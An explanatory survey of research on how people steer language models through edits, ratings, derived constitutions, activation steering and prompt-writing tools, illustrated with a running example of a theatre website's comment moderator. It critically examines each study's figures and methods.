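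Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the patient's records. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, and the other two fell by 0.97 and 0.18. Filtering the edits before training, by reversing the ungrounded ones, kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of faithfulness. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and their judgments broadly matched these scores. They judged the untrained model more faithful than the one trained on all the edits in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine.

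Real edits could do less damage. The simulated editor lengthened one model's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas a hurried clinician might add a single line. The public records may also lack notes that the original clinicians had, which would make some well-supported additions look ungrounded.

Jeong and colleagues also tried removing "personal" edits, such as a preference for bullet points, because they wanted a model that would suit clinicians in general. For someone steering her own model, those edits often matter most. Nora, for example, would want the model to learn her dry tone and forget the phone call. It may be hard to separate personal edits from general improvements automatically. The filter agreed with expert reviewers on this distinction in only 13 of 25 cases, and the three reviewers of each edit all agreed with one another in only 16.

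## Studies of steering by ratings and comparisons

Rating takes Nora less effort than editing. The model writes two replies to a rejected commenter, and she clicks the one she likes better.

Nora's click doesn't show whether the reply she chose was good or only less bad than the other. A score out of five rates a single reply, but people use such scales differently, and Nora may be stricter on some days than on others.

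A click also leaves out the reason for the choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of rated answers. A user had written "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and a rater had to choose between two polite requests for clarification. The rater chose the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". A model trained only on the choice could learn to write longer answers when the rater wanted politer ones.

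### Three ways to adjust a chatbot's recommendations

One way around the missing reason is to decide in advance what the choice will be about. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, did this using activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while it produces text but leaves its parameters alone. To steer recommendations by cost, they had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 sample recommendations for people who want luxury and as many for people on a budget. They fed both sets to Google's small model Gemma 2 9B and found the direction in its internal numbers that best separated them. Adding that direction during a conversation makes the recommendations more luxurious, and subtracting it makes them cheaper:

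steered state = original state + strength × direction

Users saw the strength on a scale from −100 (budget) to 100 (luxury). Three chatbots set it in different ways:

- The slider chatbot let people choose the strength themselves and change it at any time.
- The calibration chatbot first asked people to compare pairs of answers produced at different strengths. Suppose answer A has a strength of −60 and B a strength of 60. If Nora slightly prefers B, A moves halfway towards it, to 0. If she then slightly prefers A, B moves to 30. After two or three rounds, the chatbot uses the average of the two, which here is 15.
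- The learning chatbot estimated the strength from people's messages. A complaint that gifts were too expensive moved it towards budget, and the chatbot displayed its current estimate.

A fourth chatbot had no steering and followed only typed requests. Fourteen people used all four in random order, each for a different task: choosing a gift, planning a trip to Paris, finding a restaurant or picking recipes. Each task had its own scale, such as "touristy" to "hipster" for the trip. Participants had rated their own preferences beforehand. To measure how luxurious a reply was, for example, the researchers compared its embedding with those of reviews of expensive and cheap businesses.

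| Chatbot | Correlation of replies with stated preference | Correlation of replies with steering strength | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6 people |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 0.04 | 3 people |
| Learning | 0.26 | 0.40 | 5 people |
| Typed requests only | 0.11 | – | nobody |

Calibration appears to fit best, but the strength set by calibration was almost unrelated to the replies people received. Bo and colleagues explain that people corrected bad settings by typing. One participant's choices led to a strength of −75, strongly towards budget, but the participant then kept asking for "reputable or designer options". Some of the good fit therefore came from what people typed rather than from the comparisons. The unsteered chatbot's poor result is harder to interpret as a result, because its users could type the same requests.

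The steered chatbots also had an advantage because the researchers had built into them the scale used to measure the replies. Someone using the unsteered chatbot might have described a friend's taste in jewellery and never mentioned price. The researchers call the unsteered chatbot a relatively weak baseline. The significance tests also seem to count several replies per person, because a correlation of 0.46 across 14 people would not be significant.

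Participants' ratings of control, satisfaction and willingness to use a chatbot again, on seven-point scales, did not differ significantly between chatbots. They did expect the three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. The study didn't measure mental demand, so the evidence about effort is indirect. Average conversation length ranged from 4.6 to 6 turns, with no significant difference. Calibration had the fewest turns, but the count excludes the work of calibrating. People using the slider wrote slightly shorter messages, and at least one used it to avoid describing a preference in words.

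The interviews help explain why opinions were divided. The slider suited people who wanted explicit control throughout. The learning chatbot suited people whose preferences shifted as they talked, or who wanted to "just dump my thoughts" and leave the rest to the system. But another participant found its displayed estimate "judgy". Calibration suited people with stable preferences who didn't mind some work at the start. One participant compared it to an eye test, and another liked that it didn't depend on "a word that you and the AI are defining differently", which is an advantage over a written rule.

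Nora couldn't easily set up any of these herself. Somebody would first have to guess that dryness matters to her, collect dry and warm replies, and have access to the model's internal numbers.

### Turning choices into principles

Another approach is to collect ordinary choices and work out the reasons afterwards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives a constitution from choices, reversing the usual procedure.

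1. Propose: a language model looks at each pair and her choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "choose the shorter reply".
2. Cluster: software groups suggestions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random.
3. Test: a language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It picks a reply or marks the principle as irrelevant.
4. Filter: the software drops principles that don't help to predict her choices or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top few.

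If "choose the shorter reply" is right 21 times and wrong 9 times, it scores 12. If "choose the reply that names the actor" applies to only five pairs and is right every time, it scores 5. The ranking therefore favours rough principles that apply often over exact ones that rarely apply, so a short constitution may leave out something Nora feels strongly about.

Testing and filtering matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed these steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

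The method is most useful for unusual preferences. The researchers took a public set of choices between model answers, reversed every choice, and derived constitutions from 65 pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. A constitution didn't help on the original choices, because GPT-4o's choices already matched most people's preferences. Nora's wish for replies that never apologise may be unusual enough for a constitution to help.

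The researchers also made personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. One user had made nine choices and the other twelve. Each constitution helped to predict its own user's choices but not the other's. However, the principles were derived from the same choices they predicted, so this result doesn't measure how well they fit new cases. With so few choices, some principles will match by luck, since random picks have about a 2% chance of being right on at least eight of nine pairs.

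A constitution that predicts a person's choices well may not describe what they were thinking. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions can explain the same choices equally well. On a larger set from Chatbot Arena, the principle of choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices to which it applied. Few raters would have listed that as a goal. But Nora can read this principle and delete it, unlike the numbers inside a reward model.

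### Principles from choices and from stated reasons

Asking people for their reasons should reduce the guesswork. Bell and colleagues tested this by having people compare two constitutions of ten principles each. They derived one from choices alone, using the inverse method. They took five principles of the other from the reasons raters wrote for the same choices, and five from a separate survey about how AI systems should behave in general.

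Of 101 participants recruited online, 51 compared the two whole constitutions. Their answers were:

| Question | Reasons and survey | Choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community better accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

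For the last three questions, participants rated each constitution on a five-point scale, and the table shows which one they rated higher. The paper's win rates of 71% to 96% leave out ties, so its 74% for coherence, for example, corresponds to only half of the participants who answered.

The other 50 participants each rated six single principles, three from each constitution, and the large preference disappeared. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, principles from the preferred constitution averaged 4.44 and those derived from choices alone averaged 4.57. All nine average ratings were slightly higher for the principles derived from choices alone. The paper reports a significant difference on only one of seven qualities, although its intervals exclude zero for both fairness (a gap of 0.25) and resistance to distortion (0.18).

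The content of the constitutions may explain this result. At least four of the ten principles derived from choices alone are about giving detail or elaboration, and none of the ten mentions harm, bias or false information. Each principle is reasonable on its own, so readers can see the repetition and gaps only by reading the whole list. The form of the question may also have contributed, because most people agree with any sensible principle, which pushes single ratings towards the top of the scale, whereas a side-by-side comparison forces a choice.

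The result is weaker evidence for collecting reasons than it seems, because the preferred constitution also drew on the survey. All participants who said they valued safety, ethics or fairness preferred that constitution, and these themes were much more common in the survey than in the reasons. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey statements but only 0.7% of the reasons for choices. People comparing two ordinary answers rarely have cause to object to discrimination. Testing a third constitution made only from the written reasons would have shown how much those reasons contributed.

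The participants also had not supplied the choices or reasons themselves. Their answers show which constitution they approved of, but not how well it captured anyone's preferences.

### What a constitution does to a model

People may approve of a constitution but not of the model it produces. Bell and colleagues trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers categorised the answers and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of those from the model trained on choices alone and 11% of those from the other. These results supported the participants who had noticed that one constitution neglected safety.

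Reading the constitutions was a poorer guide to the models' other behaviour. Participants cited factual accuracy most often as the reason for their preference, but the two models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. They also scored nearly the same on a standard test of social bias, although many participants had preferred one constitution for its fairness. A principle can't supply facts that a model lacks, so the knowledge test may have been a poor measure of the constitutions' effect on accuracy. On the provocative prompts, the researchers found misinformation in 7% of one model's answers and none of the other's. However, those prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so they show the constitutions' effects on the kind of prompt that training had focused on.

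A constitution can also leave decisions open. Suppose Nora's contains "be brief" and "give the reason", and the model has to choose between a short reply without a reason and a longer one with a reason. The two principles conflict, and nothing in the list determines which takes priority.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same principles, using three public collections of choices and six language models. In one, a language model read the whole constitution and picked an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The language model matched people's choices in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote.

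The language model's small lead may not be due to the constitution. Clifford and colleagues point out that a model given a vague list can fill the gaps with its own preferences. If those match most people's, the constitution will seem to explain more than it does.

Models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time. A model asked twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model, and the rest from different interpretations. If Nora switches to a new model, she should test her constitution again even if she hasn't changed it.

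Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by dropping weak ones early and having a model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing cases where they gave the right and wrong answers. This raised agreement between the two ways of applying a constitution to 78% and made the majority vote almost as accurate as the language model (64.6% vs. 65.5%). Different models still disagreed about as often as before on which answer a principle favoured.

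### What comments add to a rating

Nora could avoid some of this reconstruction by adding a comment when she rejects a reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared comments with different amounts of detail. They started with good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model insert an error, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code. Other models then tried to improve the answers. The table shows how often they fixed the error:

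| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

"Something is wrong" is the closest equivalent of a thumbs down. It improved both models' answers only about a third as much as full instructions did. This fraction is approximate, because the researchers tested the two vaguer kinds of feedback on fewer answers. The feedback also came from a model that had information about the error, so it was probably more accurate than a user's would be.

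Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 comments from real conversations. Gemini resolved the problem in 89% of cases when given the user's comment and in 70% without it. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53% with the comment. These figures are less reliable because a third model decided whether each revision had addressed the comment, which favours revisions written with the comment in view. When a person checked a sample of the model's decisions, agreement was low (a kappa of 0.24).

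The researchers had also removed comments that expressed personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Those are often the most important comments for someone steering her own model. They might help even more than corrections, since a model can find a coding error unaided but can't infer that someone is vegan.

Letting a model do the rating would save Nora many clicks, but it could lose what her comments had added. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare revisions made with and without the users' comments. In cases where only the revision made with the comment had solved the problem, the model chose that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% of the time when Qwen had. The researchers found signs that it favoured changes in style over corrections of content. If Nora complained that a reply gave no reason, such a judge might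 choose a more polished version that still gave no reason.

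## Observing people as they write principles, with and without help

A comment such as "this reply gives no reason" can help a model fix one reply. To get reasons in future replies, the user has to turn the comment into a rule and decide which replies it should cover. Researchers have watched people write such rules on their own and with software that suggests rules or finds conversations where the rules fail.

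### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, asked ten people who weren't AI experts to design a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe, and to think aloud as they worked. Their programming experience varied, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with one of the researchers. They steered GPT-3 by writing instructions. The researchers' tool also let participants collect failed conversations and try new instructions on them, which would have shown whether a change helped more than once.

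Participants rarely worked so systematically. They chatted with the bot until something bothered them, changed the instructions and tried again. Once the bot did what they wanted, they tended to move on without checking whether the change worked in other conversations or had broken something that used to work. If the bot ignored an instruction once, a participant might decide that it couldn't follow it at all.

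One conversation is poor evidence of whether a rule works, because a model can respond differently to the same instruction. Suppose Nora's rule "give the reason" works in eight replies out of ten. If she tries it once, she has a 20% chance of seeing it fail, and she might then discard a rule that usually works. Otherwise she will see it succeed and won't learn that it sometimes fails. With ten tries, she would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure.

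Comparing two wordings is even harder. Suppose the old wording works 60% of the time and the new one 80%. If Nora tries each once, the new wording will do better in 32% of cases, the old one will do better in 12%, and she will see no difference in the other 56%.

Participants also brought expectations from teaching people. They preferred telling the bot what to do over showing it sample dialogue, although examples often steer a model well. A human assistant told to "check that the cook is keeping up" will probably do so throughout the recipe, and can ask what the instruction means. A model might check only once, and the person who wrote the instruction may see that check and believe the instruction worked.

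Ten think-aloud sessions can show what goes wrong, but not how common each problem is. GPT-3 was also much worse at following instructions than today's models, so some of the failures that frustrated participants would now be rarer. But a better model doesn't by itself make users test more carefully, and the people who revised prompts for the newer GPT-4o in *Prompting in the Dark* also made little progress.

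### What people want their rules to do

Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023), in *ConstitutionMaker*, began by watching eight designers and software engineers write principles for chatbots of their choice. The bots' answers were often passable, so participants found it hard to imagine better ones. When participants disliked something, they had to put their reaction into words and then turn it into a principle. Someone might be annoyed that a bot hadn't introduced itself and still not know what to write. Principles generally worked better if they specified what should happen and when.

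The researchers collected 79 principles from these sessions and follow-ups. Some applied to every message, such as "Act grumpy all the time" and "Limit responses to 20 words". Others applied only under a condition, which could concern the whole conversation (the user has supplied all the travel details), the user's latest message (she mentions what she ate last night) or what the bot is about to do (list suggestions). Some took several messages to carry out. For example, one participant wanted a role-playing game to put small obstacles in the player's way and never let a first attempt succeed.

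A conditional principle can fail in two ways. Suppose Nora writes, "If a comment insults someone, name the person in your reply." The model may not recognise a sly remark as an insult, and so never apply the instruction, or it may recognise the insult and name the wrong person. Nora can't detect either problem from a test conversation in which nobody insults anyone, so an author may check several outputs without testing the principle she just wrote.

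### Turning praise and criticism into principles

ConstitutionMaker is a tool that takes over part of the conversion from reaction to principle. At each turn, the chatbot offers three candidate replies, and the author can respond to any of them in one of these ways:

- Kudos: a language model suggests three reasons why the reply is good, and the author picks one or writes her own.
- Critique: the model suggests three reasons why the reply is bad, and the author again picks one or writes her own.
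- Rewrite: the author changes the reply, and the model describes how the two versions differ.

The model then turns the reason or the difference into a principle, using the conversation to work out when it should apply. For example, the criticism that a music bot didn't ask about the user's preferences might become an instruction to ask which genres or artists the user listens to before recommending anything. The author can edit the principle. The software adds it to the chatbot's prompt, and the author can rewind the conversation to see its effect.

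Petridis and colleagues tested the tool with 14 employees of a large technology company, including designers, engineers and data scientists. All had written at least a few prompts before. Each person wrote principles for two chatbots, one that planned holidays and one that planned meals. They spent 20 minutes on one chatbot with the full tool and 20 minutes on the other with a reduced version, which showed one reply at a time and left participants to write every principle themselves. The researchers varied the order of the tools and which chatbot was paired with each tool.

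Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements about each tool on a seven-point scale:

| Statement, in brief | Full tool | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| My rules can effectively guide the bot | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| It was easy to turn my feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| I had to work very hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 |

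All four differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing several statements. The difference on a fifth statement, about thinking of diverse rules, was not significant. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the full tool.

They also wrote more principles with it, averaging 6.78 per chatbot compared with 4.42, or one every three minutes instead of every four and a half, including the time spent chatting with the bot. The researchers had encouraged everyone to write at least ten, as a goal, but had told them to write only ones they thought would be useful.

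More principles don't necessarily make a better chatbot, and the researchers warn that a model may stop applying older ones as the list grows. People using the reduced version mostly wrote a principle when the bot had done something wrong. One participant said, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." With three replies to compare, people more often found one they liked, and they wrote some of the additional principles to get more replies like it.

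This could be useful when a bot does the right thing only some of the time. If Nora sees a single reply to a rejected commenter and it has the dry tone she likes, she has no reason to ask for that tone. Seeing two more replies without it shows her that she can't count on getting it.

### Whose words the principles used

The 95 principles that participants produced with the full tool came from these sources:

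| Source of the principle | Reason suggested by the model | Reason written by the participant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudos | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Critique | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Rewriting a reply | – | – | 13 |
| Written by hand | – | – | 14 |

Participants usually explained what was wrong with a reply in their own words, but used the model's words to explain what was right. Of the 95 principles, 45 began with a reason the model had suggested. The model also drafted the wording of 81, though participants could change it.

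Picking a reason from a list is probably one cause of the lower mental demand. It also makes it harder to tell whether a principle expresses the writer's own preference or only one she is willing to accept. In one case, a food bot was asked which of several restaurants had the best thin-crust pizza, and it named one without mentioning the others. The participant disliked this answer but "didn't have a concrete reason why yet", and chose the suggestion that the reply had left out the other places. The resulting principle led to replies that compared the crusts, but he described the suggested reasons as including "at least one of many potential reasons" for his dislike. He might equally have picked a suggestion that the bot sounded too confident, which would have led to a different principle.

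The suggestions may also have changed what people thought, as GPT-4o's explanations may have done in *Prompting in the Dark*. Petridis and colleagues didn't test for this. A study could do so by asking participants for their own reason before showing them any suggestions, then counting how many switched.

Rewriting was the least popular of the three features. Participants found it cumbersome and preferred to say what they liked or disliked. The conversations were short exchanges about holidays and meals, where a remark could cover most of what people wanted. Nora might find rewriting more worthwhile for tone, such as how dry a reply can be before it seems rude.

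Some preferences didn't suit written principles. One participant wanted a slider to shorten the bot's replies. He found it odd to write a sentence for this because he wasn't sure how the model would interpret it. Another wanted to draw the conversation as a path with forks, because her list of principles didn't show which parts of the conversation each one applied to.

The full tool combined several kinds of help, so the study can't show how much of its effect came from seeing three replies and how much from the suggested reasons or the automatic wording. The researchers also didn't test the finished chatbots in new conversations. Participants thought the bot followed the tool's principles better when they rewound a conversation, but they were judging only a few replies to messages they had already sent. The results are good evidence that the tool made writing principles feel easier for people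 used to prompting, but they leave open whether the chatbots fitted those people's wishes better.

### From one remark to a general rule

A participant in the ConstitutionMaker study asked the holiday bot to help him narrow down a few options. The bot asked him some questions first, without any principle telling it to, and he liked that it was gathering information. His approval then became a principle that made the bot worse:

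1. He liked the bot's habit of finding out about a user before recommending anything.
2. He chose a suggested reason that praised the bot for asking about his budget.
3. The model turned that reason into "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options."
4. From then on, the bot asked about the budget and nothing else before recommending a destination.

Most of the meaning was lost at the second step, where the suggested reason mentioned only the budget question, which was just one example of what he liked. The third step turned that reason into a principle faithfully, so comparing the two would have revealed no mistake. At the fourth step, the bot treated the one required question as the only question to ask. The principle doesn't rule out other questions, but it doesn't mention them either, and the bot had asked a wider range before the principle existed.

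A principle can also be too vague to have any effect. Another participant, using the reduced version, told the food bot to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences," but wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan. A bot could follow that principle by considering preferences a user happened to mention, without ever asking about allergies. Such vague principles often made no difference to the bot's replies, which frustrated people.

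The typical problem with principles written in the reduced version was vagueness. With the full tool, the typical problem was that principles were too narrow, but this was rare. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the reduced version felt more like an ordinary chat, so people wrote as they would speak. With the full tool, people gave feedback on one reply at a time, which tied their principles to the details of that reply.

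The model sometimes converted feedback into principles well. One participant told the holiday bot that she was planning a week in Japan, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She wrote that the reply was bad because it ignored the user's interests. The model turned this into a principle that the bot should ask about interests when a user mentions a location, before offering an itinerary. She said the principle expressed what she meant better than she could. She hadn't specified when the bot should ask, and the model inferred this from the conversation.

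It could do so because the complaint already described the general fault, whereas the man who liked the budget question had endorsed a reason that covered only one instance. If a reason is too narrow, a few earlier messages may not show how far the author wants to extend it.

Principles can also conflict when they leave out the context that prompted them. One participant asked the holiday bot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, and wrote "Provide >= 10 recommendations." Later he asked which option the bot recommended, and when it praised all of them, he wrote a principle demanding a single recommendation. The bot then alternated between long lists and single answers. Each principle made sense in the conversation that prompted it, because he first wanted options and then wanted help choosing. But he didn't limit the first principle to the first situation, so it also applied to the second.

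Petridis and colleagues suggest having a language model check every pair of principles for conflicts. Seven principles make 21 pairs and twenty make 190, which is tedious for a person to check but easy for software. This check would probably catch the two hotel principles. It would miss the budget principle, which didn't conflict with anything the author had written down. They also suggest having a model ask questions about a vague principle, such as which follow-up questions the bot should ask. They didn't test either idea.

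Nora could look for both kinds of mistake with a few cases of her own. Suppose the model writes "We're terribly sorry, but we can't publish your comment" to the man who called an actor a fat fraud, and she complains, "Too grovelling." The rule "Never say 'terribly sorry'" is too narrow, because the model could write "We deeply regret" instead. "Never apologise" may be too broad, because she would want to apologise if the filter rejected a fair review by mistake and its author complained. She would find these problems by trying the rules on a differently worded apology and on a commenter who deserves one, but not by trying them only on the original reply.

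### Letting a chatbot talk to simulated users

Most people don't think of such cases unprompted, as the cooking study found. Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni (2025), in *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving*, tried to solve this by having the chatbot hold many of its conversations with another bot. Their tool, VisionForge, deals with things a chatbot must not do. These are hard to specify because naming a forbidden topic in a prompt can draw a model towards it.

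Suppose Nora adds a chatbot that answers questions about the theatre's performances, and it must never discuss an actor's health. VisionForge would work roughly like this:

1. She enters her system prompt and the behaviour she wants to prevent. The software checks that the restriction is compatible with guidelines on accuracy and harm, and proposes a change if it isn't.
2. The software suggests a simulated user, perhaps a subscriber who wants to know why an understudy performed last night. She can change this character or try others.
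3. The two bots talk without her. After each exchange, the software checks whether her chatbot has discussed an actor's health.
4. If it has, a language model looks back through the conversation for the message that triggered the mistake, and outlines a better response. Here it might suggest giving tonight's cast without explaining the change.
5. A language model uses the collected triggers and responses to rewrite her system prompt.

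Nora would start with a general prohibition and end with instructions for specific situations. ConstitutionMaker goes the other way, from a specific reply to a more general principle. Both approaches depend on which conversations they include. If no simulated subscriber asks whether the leading lady is pregnant, VisionForge's list will not address that question directly.

Twelve people designed chatbots with and without VisionForge. With it, they explored about twice as much of the range of possible conversations, and their chatbots avoided the forbidden behaviour 22% more effectively. Both improvements were statistically significant. The chatbots also performed more consistently. The 22% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If chatbots designed without the tool had avoided the behaviour in 70% of conversations, those designed with it would have avoided it in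 about 85% on the first reading, or 92% on the second.

Nora's chatbot could protect the actors' privacy perfectly by answering every question with "I can't help with that," so the avoidance figure alone doesn't show whether a chatbot is useful. The follow-up study with 60 people recruited online therefore matters as much as that figure. It confirmed that the VisionForge chatbots were better at avoiding the forbidden topics, and found no loss in qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

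The designers themselves believed they had been about equally successful with and without the tool. Park and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that people may not easily see how such tools help them.

One possible explanation is that the two ways of working give authors different evidence about failure. Someone who tests a chatbot in two or three conversations may see no mistakes and feel successful. Watching it talk to a series of simulated users reveals mistakes the author would otherwise have missed, and may leave them less confident even after the software has corrected the prompt. The main results don't show whether this happened. If it did, asking people how successful they feel would favour tools that reveal fewer failures.

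In *Promptimizer*, the mismatch went the other way. Participants saw an advantage in guided refinement that didn't appear in the test scores. An author's satisfaction is therefore an unreliable guide to what the model does. This matters for ConstitutionMaker, whose evidence that principles guided the bots better came from the people who wrote them. Their reports of mental demand don't have this problem, because they were describing their own experience.

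The designers judged how well they had done overall but didn't predict what their chatbots would say in particular conversations, so none of this measures foresight directly.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the simulated conversations from that of the automatic rewriting. Participants might have written equally good prompts by hand after seeing the same failures. Or the software might have improved their prompts even if they hadn't watched any conversations, as ProTeGi did for filters. Showing people the failures but leaving the rewriting to them would help to separate these explanations, and might also change how successful they felt.

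### Communities that revise a bot case by case

When several people share a bot, they may disagree about what a rule means without realising it. The members of a theatre club can all accept "Welcome newcomers warmly" but disagree about what the bot should say to a newcomer whose first message is an insult. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built a system for such groups. Members propose a change to their bot, edit and test its instructions together, and put the new version into use once enough of them agree it's ready.

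The system helps them test by generating what Kuo and colleagues call case-based provocations. Each shows how the bot would act in a situation that might reveal a gap between the behaviour the instructions produce and what members want, or a disagreement among members. The situations target known weaknesses of beginners' prompts. Some prompts are so ambiguous that a model can't distinguish situations that call for different responses. Others, like the principle about holiday budgets, fit one situation so closely that they fail in similar ones. Changing a prompt can also worsen the bot's behaviour in situations the author has stopped checking or never considered.

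For the theatre club, the software might show the bot greeting a member who has returned after a year's absence as though she were new, or replying "So glad you're here!" to the newcomer who had just insulted the director. Members can vote on whether the bot acted well. If they agree that it didn't, they can change the instruction. If they're split, no rewording of "warmly" would settle the disagreement, and they have to discuss it first.

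This resembles reflective equilibrium, a method in political philosophy that Kuo and colleagues trace to John Rawls. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise either one until the two agree. The most useful cases are those where people reject the answer that follows from a principle, or disagree with one another. Adding a new condition every time someone dislikes a reply would be a poor version of the method, because sometimes people should change their first reaction instead. For example, after seeing the greeting to the returning member, the club might decide that it doesn't mind the bot greeting her twice.

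The researchers first ran an online experiment comparing the provocations with test cases from a more generic method. Participants thought the provocations revealed more ways to improve a bot and were more likely to bring out different views within a community. These are opinions, and a case that seems likely to divide a community may not do so.

Six communities on Discord, a chat platform, then used the system for five days and adapted their bots to their own needs and customs. Unlike the employees who wrote principles for a holiday bot, the community members were designing bots they would use themselves, and they had to persuade one another before making changes. The field study is therefore a more realistic test of whether people can revise written instructions after seeing concrete cases.

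The study gives less information about how much the cases improved the bots. The researchers wanted to learn how communities would use the system, and showing that the cases caused an improvement would require a comparison with similar communities that wrote instructions without them. Five days is also a short time to study a shared bot, because some effects appear only gradually. Kuo and colleagues mention that bots Wikipedia volunteers built to undo vandalism also discouraged new contributors, whom the encyclopedia was trying to keep. A test case can show how a bot handles one edit, but it may take months of ordinary use to discover that newcomers have stopped coming back.

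## Experiments on whether people can predict what their instructions will do

Anyone who writes a system prompt starts with a guess about how the model will behave. Test cases like those the Discord communities used can correct that guess, but people who run few tests rely heavily on it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people for their guess before they saw any replies.

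### Guessing a chatbot's character from its prompt

Eighty Americans recruited online each wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters for a chatbot that would support someone through difficult times. They then rated the character they expected the chatbot to have on eight scales from 0 to 10, each between two opposites, such as honest and sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with people to please them). The researchers compared these ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal numbers.

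They analysed the two ends of each scale separately, which made sixteen traits. They dropped "toxic" because no prompt produced a toxic score. Participants misjudged eleven of the other fifteen traits by a statistically significant amount:

| Compared with the scores, participants expected | Traits (size of the error) |
|---|---|
| More | encouraging (1.19), casual (1.06), honest (1.06), funny (1.04), factual (0.98), empathetic (0.74), antisocial (0.23) |
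| Less | serious (1.82), sycophantic (0.42), formal (0.35), respectful (0.29) |
| About the same | unempathetic, social, hallucinatory, discouraging |

The size of an error is the average gap between rating and score, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. For "respectful", the paper reports 0.17, the same as for "discouraging", but the test statistic implies 0.29.

Karny and colleagues describe the pattern as an optimism bias, in which people overestimate good traits and underestimate bad ones. This fits most of the errors, but participants also expected their chatbots to be slightly more antisocial and less respectful than the chatbots scored, and their largest error concerned seriousness, which is neither good nor bad.

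The eleven errors also come from only eight ratings. Someone who places a chatbot too close to "honest" also places it too far from "sycophantic", and the analysis can count both as errors. Every scale produced at least one error, so the problem was widespread, but people made fewer separate mistakes than "eleven of fifteen" suggests.

Participants were better at judging which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions correlated with the scores for all fifteen traits (0.68 for empathy). Predictions can correlate with scores and still have a large average error. If three people predict 6, 7 and 8 and the scores are 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though everyone is off by three points. Nora would probably know which of two prompts would make her replies drier, but she might misjudge how dry either would be.

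### How the researchers calculated the scores

The scores came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model that ran the chatbots. Its internal numbers, called activations, are open to inspection. For empathy, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job.
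2. Llama responded to every situation under each of the ten prompts, which gave 400 responses. The software recorded the activations for each one.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy of each response from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the compassionate prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the detached prompts only if they scored below 50.
4. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one. The result is a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to empathy.
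5. For each participant's prompt, the software took the activations at the last token and measured how far they pointed in that direction.
6. It divided a positive result by the highest score that a set of extreme test prompts had reached, and a negative result by the size of the lowest. This put every score between −1 and 1.

The fifth step uses this formula, where a stands for the activations at the end of the prompt and b for the persona vector:

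score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The top line multiplies each number in a by the matching number in b and adds up the products. The bottom line is the length of b. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a is (2, 1) and b is (3, 4), the top line is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and the length of b is 5, so the score is 10 / 5 = 2. If the most empathetic test prompt scored 4, the final score is 2 / 4 = 0.5, and the chatbot counts as 0.5 empathetic and 0 unempathetic.

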